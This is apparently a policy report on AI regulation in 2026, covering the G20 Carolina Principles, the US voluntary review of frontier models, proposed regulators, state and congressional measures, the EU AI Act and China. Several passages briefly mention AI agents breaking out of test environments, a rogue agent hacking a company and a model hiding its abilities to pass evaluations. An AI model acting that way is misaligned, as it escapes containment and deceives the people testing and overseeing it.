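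Many countries would struggle to staff even one team. The UN panel suggests setting up national and regional safety institutes and sending technical experts to work inside regulators. Hassabis hopes an American body would become the starting point for shared international standards. That would spare other countries much of the expense, but they would rely on judgements made in the United States, largely about American companies and paid for by those companies.

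To guard against that last problem, he proposes that independent members hold a majority on the board and that the body eventually write its own secret tests, although it would at first develop tests in consultation with the companies. It is unclear whether this would be enough. A handful of developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models, so a new body would probably have to recruit from the companies it would judge. Existing regulators would face the same difficulty if they took on the work.

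### Should companies need approval before release?

Approval before release is the most restrictive option, and Sacks's objections apply to it most strongly. His comparison with medicines may still overstate the delay. According to Axios, after Washington froze Anthropic's most powerful models in June, the company negotiated their release in two and a half weeks, even though there were no established rules or procedures. Reviews can evidently be short, but a single hurried negotiation is poor evidence that a short review would find a dangerous ability.

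Whether a queue forms depends on staffing as well as review length. If five developers each submitted a model every two months, the agency would receive 30 a year. If each review took 30 days, one team would complete about 12 in the first year and leave 18 models waiting. Three teams could complete 36, so no lasting queue would form. Every model would reach the public a month late, but each developer could still release one every two months. Sacks's fear of a "DMV for AI" is reasonable if the agency is short of specialists, and the UN panel's findings suggest that it would be.

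In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern compared FDA approval times for the first high-risk medical device of each kind with those for later ones. Approval took 7.2 months (34 percent) longer for the first devices. Stern estimated that a delay of that length added at least 7 percent to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. She also found that small firms were less likely to introduce the first device of a kind, which is consistent with Sacks's argument that approval favours established companies.

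Stern's other findings are more encouraging for supporters of approval. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference in waiting times, but the regulator shortened them considerably by publishing objective guidelines. Much of the delay seems to have come from uncertainty about what the regulator wanted. This study is closer to the AI dispute than the one on apps because it covers approval before sale. However, medical devices change slowly, so guidelines for them can stay useful for years, while Hassabis expects to update his tests about every quarter.

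His exemption for models below the frontier would also spare most start-ups. Under such a rule, the founders of Google and Meta, Sacks's example, would probably not have needed permission for their first products. A start-up would have to go through the process only if it built one of the most capable models in the world, and by then it would presumably have raised a great deal of money.

Approval before release may not prevent the harms that people fear. The Hugging Face breach occurred during testing, before an approval authority would normally make its decision. A rule that led developers to run more tests of dangerous abilities could cause more breaches, unless it also required them to isolate the models properly. People often cite the breach when arguing for stricter oversight, but it supports rules on containment and accident reporting more strongly than it supports approval before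 release. Approval would also depend on the quality of the tests, and a model that can hide its abilities might pass them.

Approval before release makes most sense for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. Sacks wants governments to wait until they understand a product's effects, but waiting works only if someone can still correct the product. The UN panel rates developers of private models as the most able to limit misuse, though it calls their ability "currently insufficient". It says open-weight developers have "almost none".

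Hassabis told Axios that open models might have grave biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months, beyond any government's control. He stressed that the leading companies' private models would be dangerous too. His forecast is only one person's judgement, but the difference between open and private models matters even if he is not exactly right.

Enforcement is a serious weakness of this idea. An American authority could forbid a company in California to publish a model's weights, but it could not stop a developer in Hangzhou from publishing weights that people in the United States could download. Approval for open-weight models would work much better if the countries where they are developed applied similar tests. The most important of those countries, including China, are in the G20, so it would have been a natural place to discuss this.

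### The companies' interests

Several speakers stood to gain from the policies they recommended. Rozen and Whittington note that the largest AI companies, nearly all of them American, want either to be regulated less or to help write the rules. Government requirements could reduce their profits by slowing releases or forcing them to change their products. Zuckerberg had spent the preceding weeks presenting Meta as a leader in open-weight models, and restrictions would damage that ambition.

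Calls for stricter rules can be self-interested too. A 30-day review would be a small burden for Google, and under Hassabis's plan the frontier companies would help fund the body that sets the tests. In September, Sacks accused the leading developers of wanting an exemption from antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel". He also questioned the independence of METR, which evaluates AI models.

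These interests don't refute anyone's argument. Open-weight models may be good for hospitals in poor countries even though Meta would benefit from them, and safety tests may be necessary even if they suit Google. But a speaker's interests matter when outsiders cannot check a claim. Anyone can check whether a fraud statute covers a cloned voice, but only a developer knows how often its agents have tried to get out of a test environment, and it has little reason to publish the number. Audits and mandatory disclosure would help with this problem, and Sacks, the firmest opponent of an approval system, was open to both.

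## AI oversight inside the United States

When American officials asked other governments not to create AI regulators, they had not decided whether to create one at home. During the Chapel Hill meeting, Axios reported that the administration was still debating an industry-run watchdog for AI. The administration had finished a framework for examining some frontier models before release but had not published it. Several states had passed the kind of AI laws the White House wanted to override.

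### Federal measures from December 2025

On 11 December 2025, two days after Kratsios said in Montréal that some AI rules were necessary, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups. He wanted a single "minimally burdensome national standard".

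A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's executive order relies on lawsuits and federal funding. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws, and states with listed laws would lose access to some federal broadband funds. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state standards.

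Trump singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to produce false results to avoid treating groups differently. The worry is fair when the groups differ in what the software predicts. It doesn't apply to a hiring tool that picks 100 men and 50 women from equally qualified groups of the same size, because correcting that bias would make the software more accurate.

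The order also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, 90 days to explain when that law overrides state AI rules. The FTC proposed a statement on 1 July, more than three months late. According to *AI: The Washington Report* (2026), by the law firm Mintz, the FTC considers it deceptive for a company to covertly steer its AI's answers away from what users expect, even if a state law requires it. A company could still alter the answers if it told users clearly. This approach applies an existing law to AI, as the United States recommended to the G20, but it would also weaken state laws without a vote in Congress.

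Sacks and Kratsios were responsible for drafting a proposal for Congress, and the administration issued a national policy framework in March 2026. The framework was a recommendation, so it could not displace any state law unless Congress acted on it. The December order required the proposal to spare state laws on child safety and on the states' own use of AI, and most of those on data centres. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which the governor signed on 1 July, largely falls under the child safety exemption. From January 2027 it will require companies to stop their chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence in children.

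The administration became more involved with frontier models in the spring, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw the order as a break with earlier policy. The order also told prosecutors to prioritize AI-assisted hacking under existing criminal law, which fits Sacks's advice to the G20.

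The same order led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury and the departments of Homeland Security and Defense launched it on 14 July with AI developers, open-source software providers and operators of critical infrastructure. If, for example, two companies' models found the same flaw in the software that runs hospital scanners, the clearinghouse was supposed to confirm it, avoid duplicate work and help get a repair to the hospitals that needed it most.

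A month later, the government scaled back Gold Eagle. Under a fact sheet of 14 August, it would sort reports and remove duplicates before passing them to an existing platform. Faegre Drinker reports doubts about whether the Treasury has the authority to coordinate the work and whether keeping records of unfixed flaws in one place would attract hackers. The legal protection for companies that share such information was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. Gold Eagle is meant to use AI to defend computer systems, and it does not give any agency power over the release of AI models.

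### How the voluntary review works

The June order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), outlines a procedure that begins while a model is still in development:

1. The developer asks the government whether its model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's hacking abilities against classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision, in consultation with other officials, including Kratsios.
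3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model more widely. The order gives officials no power to refuse permission.

The 30-day period in the third step ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. News reports usually shorten this to "30 days before release". If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public in November, officials could have it from 1 September.

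The threshold is also narrow, because it is based only on cyber capabilities. The published order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. Hassabis's proposed tests would check for both dangers.

It is less clear who examines the models. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are in charge of designing the framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had its own testing agreements with companies. The framework was due by 1 August. The White House later said it had met the deadline but, according to Faegre Drinker, did not disclose the framework's contents or who the reviewers are.

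Axios reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, but the article gave no reason. One reason may be that the order requires the benchmarks to be classified. Publishing them could show attackers which abilities the government fears most, or help a developer keep a model just below the threshold. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish which office conducts the review, how a company can dispute a finding and what happens if officials discover a danger. Secrecy about the procedure makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the review is thorough or even-handed.

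Some details of the review emerged when officials met AI companies at the White House on 4 August. *The White House Convenes the AI Companies* (Yao, 2026) cites press reports that the review would cover only the most capable private models that also pose a national security risk. Open-weight models would in principle be exempt.

Yao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks the exemption for open-weight models is partly practical, because early testing is hard to arrange once many people have downloaded and modified a model. That doesn't explain why officials would skip testing before release, when an American developer still has the only copy. Yao's other explanations are more convincing. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and American officials worry that restrictions would help Chinese models gain ground abroad. As a result, the government reviews only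 models that developers can still withdraw after release.

OpenAI's Astra is the best-documented case of a model going through the review. Altman told Axios that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it". Axios did not report what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

### Partnership or unwritten approval

The administration presents the review as cooperation. Trump wrote in the June order that the United States would not "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and would work with industry on security. Under one clause, the section on model reviews cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the order, emphasizes cyber defence and American leadership in AI.

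Critics look at officials' actions as well as the order. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), a newsletter published two weeks after the order, described a "shadow AI policy" in which the White House influenced companies case by case without clear rules. Its main example was Anthropic. In June, Lutnick imposed export controls on the company's best models. Axios thought this amounted to a licensing system that could extend to other developers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, complained that the government had acted "arbitrarily and abruptly".

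The controls barred foreigners from using the models, but they also led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies complied, though they called the government's demands excessive for the safety problems it had identified.

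The administration's account is legally accurate, since a developer can decline the review without breaking any rule. But a developer that declined would know that officials had recently used export controls against a competitor, and it could not consult a published document to see what they might do next. That is a good reason to cooperate even though the review is voluntary. Companies may also have wanted the review, since Yao points out that early testing can help a company win government contracts and access to critical infrastructure. Altman's "of course" is consistent with either explanation.

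The critics' case would be stronger if officials had blocked a model after a review under the new framework. The Anthropic controls and the changes to Sol both came before the framework was finished, and a settled procedure might make such interventions rarer. But an unpublished procedure protects companies less than a law would, because officials can change it without telling the public.

### A regulator modelled on FINRA

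The confusion in June created support for a more formal arrangement. By July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission in effect delegates supervision of those firms to FINRA.

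Bessent's version would also have reported to the SEC. AI companies and Wall Street firms worried about hacking would have helped write the safety standards. The plan left open who would pay, what tests the regulator would run and how an agency that oversees securities would supervise AI developers. It resembled the body Hassabis had proposed a few days earlier, which Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had praised.

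On 23 July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that industry and the administration could soon agree on an AI regulator. Officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for makers of the most advanced models, but the effort stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

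The proposal's opponents had very different views. Sacks opposed any new AI regulator and told the G20 ministers so while colleagues in Washington were still considering one. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, drew on the history of finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026) to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

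Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that a future president could use an AI regulator to go easy on a friendly company or punish a critical one. Gadinis (2026) explains in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. By his account, the Treasury's version of the plan now had the regulator reporting to a Treasury official, whom the president could fire at will.

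Gadinis proposes that independent experts write a safety standard and outside auditors check companies against it, as in accounting. The accounting profession began writing international rules in 1973. In 2001 the board that writes them became independent of the industry that funded it, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. This is an attractive model for AI, but accountants had decades to develop their rules, and governments gave those rules legal force. Unless governments do the same for AI, a developer could ignore the standard or choose a lenient auditor.

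On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two weeks later he settled for a promise from the companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, using the name that Trump had told federal agencies to adopt for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

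- The company monitors its frontier models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties but leaves open making its measures law. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled. The promise of outside audits seems to go further than most earlier voluntary pledges, but the companies also agreed to develop the safety standards among themselves. An auditor applying those standards can establish whether a company met its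 commitments, but not whether the commitments were adequate.

### California, New York and Illinois

Some states already require part of what the six companies promised. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they handle the most serious risks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York passed a similar law in 2025. Mintz describes both as disclosure laws, meaning developers must reveal what they do about safety but do not need an outsider to check it.

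Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July, was the first state law to require the largest AI developers to have their safety practices independently audited every year. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed a threshold of computing power, so nearly all start-ups are exempt.

In Illinois, these developers also have to publish a safety framework and update it annually, issue a transparency report before deploying a model, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California would give a developer more than two weeks to report an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

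The Illinois attorney general enforces the Act and can seek up to $3 million per violation. The state did not create a new AI regulator, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act. A $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The fine may therefore deter companies less than the embarrassment of failing an audit.

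None of these laws resembles the "FDA for AI" that Sacks warned about. Illinois requires a report before deployment, but the developer does not have to wait for permission. Trump's objection in December, that companies face different rules in each state, is stronger. This is a modest problem so far for the three laws, because Illinois based its Act on the other two. It would grow if many more states set their own deadlines and audit standards.

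### Bills in Congress

A federal law could replace these state rules, but members of Congress disagreed about what it should say. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of nearly 270 pages called the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years and create federal requirements for transparency and outside audits. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Parts of the industry also opposed it, and Mintz reported in August that many observers did not expect it to get out of committee.

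Senators considered much stricter regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Gadinis reports that John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, wanted an office with the power to stop a model's release. This was a form of the government approval that Sacks had argued against in Chapel Hill less than two weeks earlier.

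Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that Trump remained opposed to regulation. That day, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). By the end of the month, bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), Everett and Gold doubted that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

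Two narrower bills respond to the hacking problem. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would turn the voluntary review into a mandatory one by the NSA and penalize developers that refused. Around the start of October, a Republican objection blocked Warner's AI safety bill, presumably this one, and he promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). In the House, the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their models and cut off dangerous users. A company that defied an emergency order could owe up to $20 million a day.

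The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The magazine's main objection is that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. In November, Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Sanders was still calling for a pause and a ban in early December, as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026), but the bill had not become law. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

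### Comparing American policy with the Carolina Principles

The US government has followed its own advice most closely in product regulation. In the summer of 2026, for example, the FDA and other health officials gathered outside experts for a month to work out how to measure the quality of clinical AI. A company that sells software for reading chest scans would get clearer criteria from a regulator it already knows, as the Principles recommend.

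The review of frontier models is harder to reconcile with the US proposal to the G20. It involves voluntary testing with companies, as the United States had proposed, and existing agencies run it. But under III.3 governments would tell companies clearly which rules apply and keep procedures predictable, which is difficult when the public cannot read the framework. Developers who have taken part presumably know more, but a newcomer would have to ask.

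| Measure | Latest step | Fit with the Carolina Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Order against state AI laws | FTC statement proposed, July 2026 | Uses existing law (III.1), but the Principles do not cover disputes between a country and its states |
| Voluntary review of frontier models | Framework finished but unpublished, August 2026 | Good on joint testing (II.3), poor on clarity (III.3) |
| Gold Eagle | Scaled back, August 2026 | Good; voluntary and run by existing departments |
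| FINRA-like regulator | Still under debate, early September 2026 | Allowed, though Washington asked others not to create new bodies |
| White House accord | Signed, 29 September 2026 | Good; relies on industry-led standards (II.3) |
| Illinois audits | Signed, July 2026 | Good if frontier risks count as novel (III.2) |
| Senate draft on blocking unsafe models | Talks stalled, late September 2026 | Allowed if current law leaves a gap (III.2), but the cost of delay counts against it (III.6) |
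| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not law, early December 2026 | Poor; a general pause gives little weight to the cost of delay (III.6) |

The Illinois law fits the text well, even though the White House is hostile to state regulation. It covers a problem that no sector regulator clearly handles, uses an existing enforcer and sets out its requirements in advance. A federal law with the same provisions would fit equally well and would also address Trump's complaint about 50 sets of rules.

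## What other members have done since September 2026

Virkkunen and representatives of Germany, France and Italy were in the audience in Chapel Hill when Musk said that things in the EU were generally illegal by default, Axios reported. The EU joined the consensus on the Carolina Principles the next day. A month earlier, the European Commission had gained the power to fine the developers of AI models. An AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), describes the EU's AI Act as the most far-reaching law of its kind in the world.

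### Why governments with stricter laws could agree

The text's many qualifiers made it easy to accept, and the Ministerial Statement adds another. In it, the G20 ministers say they aim to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks informed by" the Principles, wording that allows a government to consider the Principles and still adopt different policies.

The Principles also place more demands on countries still deciding whether to pass AI laws than on those that already have them. III.2 is about "new regulation", and the EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Under III.3, governments rely on "existing legal frameworks where possible", which for an EU member now include the AI Act. American officials presumably had older laws in mind, such as those on fraud and defective products, but the wording doesn't distinguish these from AI laws.

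Most members had settled on an approach before their ministers travelled to North Carolina:

| Member | Approach before September 2026 | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, a horizontal law (2024) | Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models, national authorities for most other systems |
| China | Separate rules for particular technologies, including generative AI (2023) | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries |
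| South Korea | AI Basic Act, a horizontal law (in force January 2026) | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, which has no fines (2025) | Existing ministries |
| India | Guidelines that rely mainly on existing law (November 2025) | Existing authorities |
| United Kingdom | Existing law, applied by sector | Existing regulators |
| Australia | National AI Plan that relies mainly on existing law (December 2025) | Existing regulators |
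| Canada | No general AI statute; a bill lapsed in January 2025 | Existing regulators |

Only two of these eight had a broad AI law with penalties, and only the EU had set up a substantial new office to enforce one. The Principles described roughly what Japan, India, the United Kingdom and Australia were already doing. The American position was less unusual in the G20 than the speeches in Chapel Hill implied, and the United States could have expected broad support for it even without the advantages of holding the chair.

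The texts also included some language that members wanted. The last aim of the Principles, III.9, ends by mentioning "supporting domestic technological capabilities", which suits any government worried about depending on American models. The Statement mentions "different levels of development" and a wish to protect people from risks. Ministers could cite these phrases at home alongside the ones Washington cared about.

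The United States was already using tariffs to press the EU over its digital laws, and a European veto would have started another quarrel over a text that required no change in European law. TechRepublic called the result a "fragile strategic detente" and said companies would still face sharply different national rules on privacy, cybersecurity and model safety. That seems right, although the article gives little evidence for its claim that China and the United States both signed to protect their market dominance.

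### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start at different times. The duties that matter most for frontier models fall on developers of "general-purpose" models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. These developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

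Developers of the most powerful models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing the model.

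In the summer of 2026, the EU amended the timetable through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Tanner and colleagues note that it delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. For hiring software and similar uses, the date moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late.

| Date | What applies |
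|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on a short list of uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce those duties; transparency rules, for example on telling people that they are talking to a chatbot |
| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring |

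The 2027 deadline for older models, which EUbusiness gives as 2 August, limits what the Commission can do at first. It can act against the developer of a model released in the spring of 2026, but the developer of one released in the spring of 2025 has another year to comply. AI companies replace their models often, so this exemption probably matters less each month.

The Act requires each member state to name authorities to supervise the AI systems used on its territory, but these can be existing bodies. Spain set up a new agency, while the German government planned to give most of the work to the regulator that already oversees telecoms and energy networks. The same horizontal law allows both choices, but only Spain's would have gone against what Washington asked for.

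### Does the Act pass the "novel considerations" test?

The EU does not have to show that the Act satisfies III.2, because the Act predates the Principles. But another country that copied the Act today would be making new regulation. To follow III.2, each rule it copied would have to address something novel and fill a gap in existing law.

The duties for general-purpose models pass fairly easily. No sector regulator was responsible for such models before the Act, and the dangers of a model that can break into computer networks are new. A critic could still object that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a poor guide to danger, since developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing power. But that objection is about which models the duties should cover, not whether older law already covered the problem.

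Hiring software is harder to judge. EU law already forbids sex discrimination in recruitment. The General Data Protection Regulation also restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone, so a duty to put a human in charge of the software overlaps with it. The duties to keep logs and check training data for bias are easier to defend, because rejected applicants would lack evidence of discrimination without them.

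The AI Act works least well for products that already need a safety assessment, which would give an American negotiator a good example of duplication. A company that sells software for reading chest scans in the EU generally has to satisfy the law on medical devices, which covers clinical evidence, risk management and monitoring after sale. The AI Act was written to add its own requirements on risk management, data and human oversight. To reduce the overlap, it let manufacturers combine the tests and paperwork for the two laws, but this still takes more work than complying with one.

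So a country could copy the Act's rules for general-purpose models and reasonably claim to be following III.2. It would find it harder to defend copying the whole Act. The Omnibus fits the Principles well, since under III.5 governments update badly calibrated requirements, and under III.6 they consider what people lose through delay.

### The first use of the Commission's powers

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. A large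 developer faces a much higher maximum fine in the EU than in Illinois, where it is $3 million per violation.

Eight days later, a procedural regulation came into force. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how a developer must give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission picks independent experts, and how a company can see the file and answer the findings against it before any fine. The American review of frontier models lacks a published procedure of this kind.

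On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak called this the first regulatory move under the Act. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

The Commission confirmed the requests publicly on 1 September, the day the Chapel Hill meeting opened. It had sent the letters at least six days earlier, which suggests they were not a reply to the Americans. Virkkunen wrote about them on LinkedIn the weekend before the meeting, saying the Commission was "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies comply. The Commission did not name the companies.

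The content of the letters is less clear. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that the questions were mostly about safety and respect for copyright. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*, a page from Nemko Digital, which sells compliance services, describes two separate sets of requests: one to AI labs about the safeguards around advanced models, and one to more than 30 companies about copyright, including the required summary of training data. If Nemko Digital is right, fewer companies may have had to answer questions about safety than the headlines suggested.

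The European Commission can request information from a developer under the provision reproduced in its *Article 91*. The answers may or may not lead to a formal investigation, but supplying false or incomplete information can itself lead to a fine. In the United States, by comparison, a developer that received questions under the voluntary review could in principle decline to answer them.

The Act may be weaker on the incidents that prompted the letters. Its definition of a serious incident mainly covers deaths, damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. An agent that breaks into a software library during a test may cause none of these. The European Commission has called its thinking on regulating AI agents "only preliminary", though it has sought outside contractors to help evaluate their safety and security.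 When journalists asked about the summer's hacks, Regnier said the Commission took them very seriously and was in close contact with the companies, but gave no details.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may help to fill that gap. The Next Web counts it among the rules Europe already had. The act's first duties, which took effect in September, require manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. If a rogue agent got into a company through a flaw in a commercial program, the program's maker might have to report it even if the agent's developer did not.

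### Are the two systems converging?

In Chapel Hill, Virkkunen disputed the sharp contrast that American officials drew between their approach and Europe's. Her best evidence was about frontier models. She told Axios that the EU was working on its own "blueprint" for testing models before deployment and giving trusted partners early access, and was discussing this with other G7 members. Trump's order of 2 June also provides for early access, first for the government and then for trusted partners, but as Tanner and colleagues point out, it does not directly mention testing. Virkkunen also wanted the EU to make its rules "easier, simpler, faster" for business, which is similar to the American position.

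The two approaches are only partly similar. Both governments want early access to the most powerful models and are worried about hacking. But the Commission can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses, while American officials rely on the developer's consent and on other pressures, such as export controls. Those pressures can be at least as strong, as Anthropic discovered in June, but companies cannot easily predict them.

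The EU and the United States have converged little on ordinary products. The EU still plans to apply a cross-sector law to hiring software from December 2027, while US federal officials have been trying to stop states from doing something similar. ChatGPT also faces strict duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. American courts and state laws sometimes produce the same safeguards, as Virkkunen says, but a company usually learns what a court requires only after someone has been harmed.

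Before the meeting, The Next Web warned that a G20 consensus against international oversight would make European enforcement look like an outlier. The American request posed a greater risk of this than the adopted text, in which the ministers neither rejected oversight nor criticised horizontal laws. News reports that said the G20 had promised to avoid new regulators may harm the EU more than the Principles themselves, because lobbyists can quote the headlines.

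### China

China could accept the Principles even though its rules are among the closest in the G20 to requiring approval before release. Since August 2023, its interim measures on generative AI have required companies offering public services that can influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The main authority is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which already policed the internet. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, pictures and sound.

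These rules fit the wording of the American request better than its purpose. China wrote separate rules for separate technologies, beginning with recommendation algorithms, and gave them to an existing regulator. It could therefore control chatbots closely without creating a new AI agency. The original American demand has a weakness here, because an existing regulator can be as strict as a new one. A ban on new institutions would have restrained a country that wanted a small testing institute, but would not have affected China's system of assessments.

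The Principles also suited China's diplomacy. Chinese officials regularly defend each state's right to govern technology within its borders, and the ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty". China could agree to that and still prefer the UN as the forum for global rules. In July, at a UN-sponsored summit in Geneva, a Chinese government research academy had invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models, according to Tanner and colleagues. The Principles do not prevent China from continuing that work.

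In the same week, the finance chiefs in Asheville failed to issue a joint communiqué because American and Chinese officials disagreed, mainly over a single phrase (The News International, *China-US G20 dispute*, 2026). Since China was willing to hold out there, it probably thought the Principles harmless or mildly useful.

Nine days after the Chapel Hill meeting, the state-run website China.com.cn carried a much less friendly commentary from the state newspaper *Global Times*. *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* (2026), by an associate professor at Fudan University, accuses the United States in its title of selfish calculation. It argues that the Principles are part of a commercial strategy in which light regulation lowers costs for American technology companies at home and opens markets abroad to the American "stack" of chips, cloud services and models.

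The commentary's best evidence is the July 2025 order on AI exports. It argues that the Principles supply rules to match the products that earlier policy supplied. It also suggests a reason for choosing the G20 over the G7, which is that Washington could see how China, India and Brazil reacted to its ideas. The commentary finds it contradictory for the US government to seek fewer barriers to AI abroad while restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick said in Chapel Hill that he saw no reason to relax those restrictions, The Star reported.

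Much of this is persuasive as an account of American motives, and Kratsios's offers of technology in Incheon and New Delhi support it. It is less reliable on the text of the Principles. The writer repeats the mistaken claim that they generally avoid new AI regulators, and wrongly says they call for lower barriers to deploying AI across borders. The commentary never mentions that China endorsed the Principles, so a reader could think the United States was still trying to persuade a sceptical G20 to accept them.

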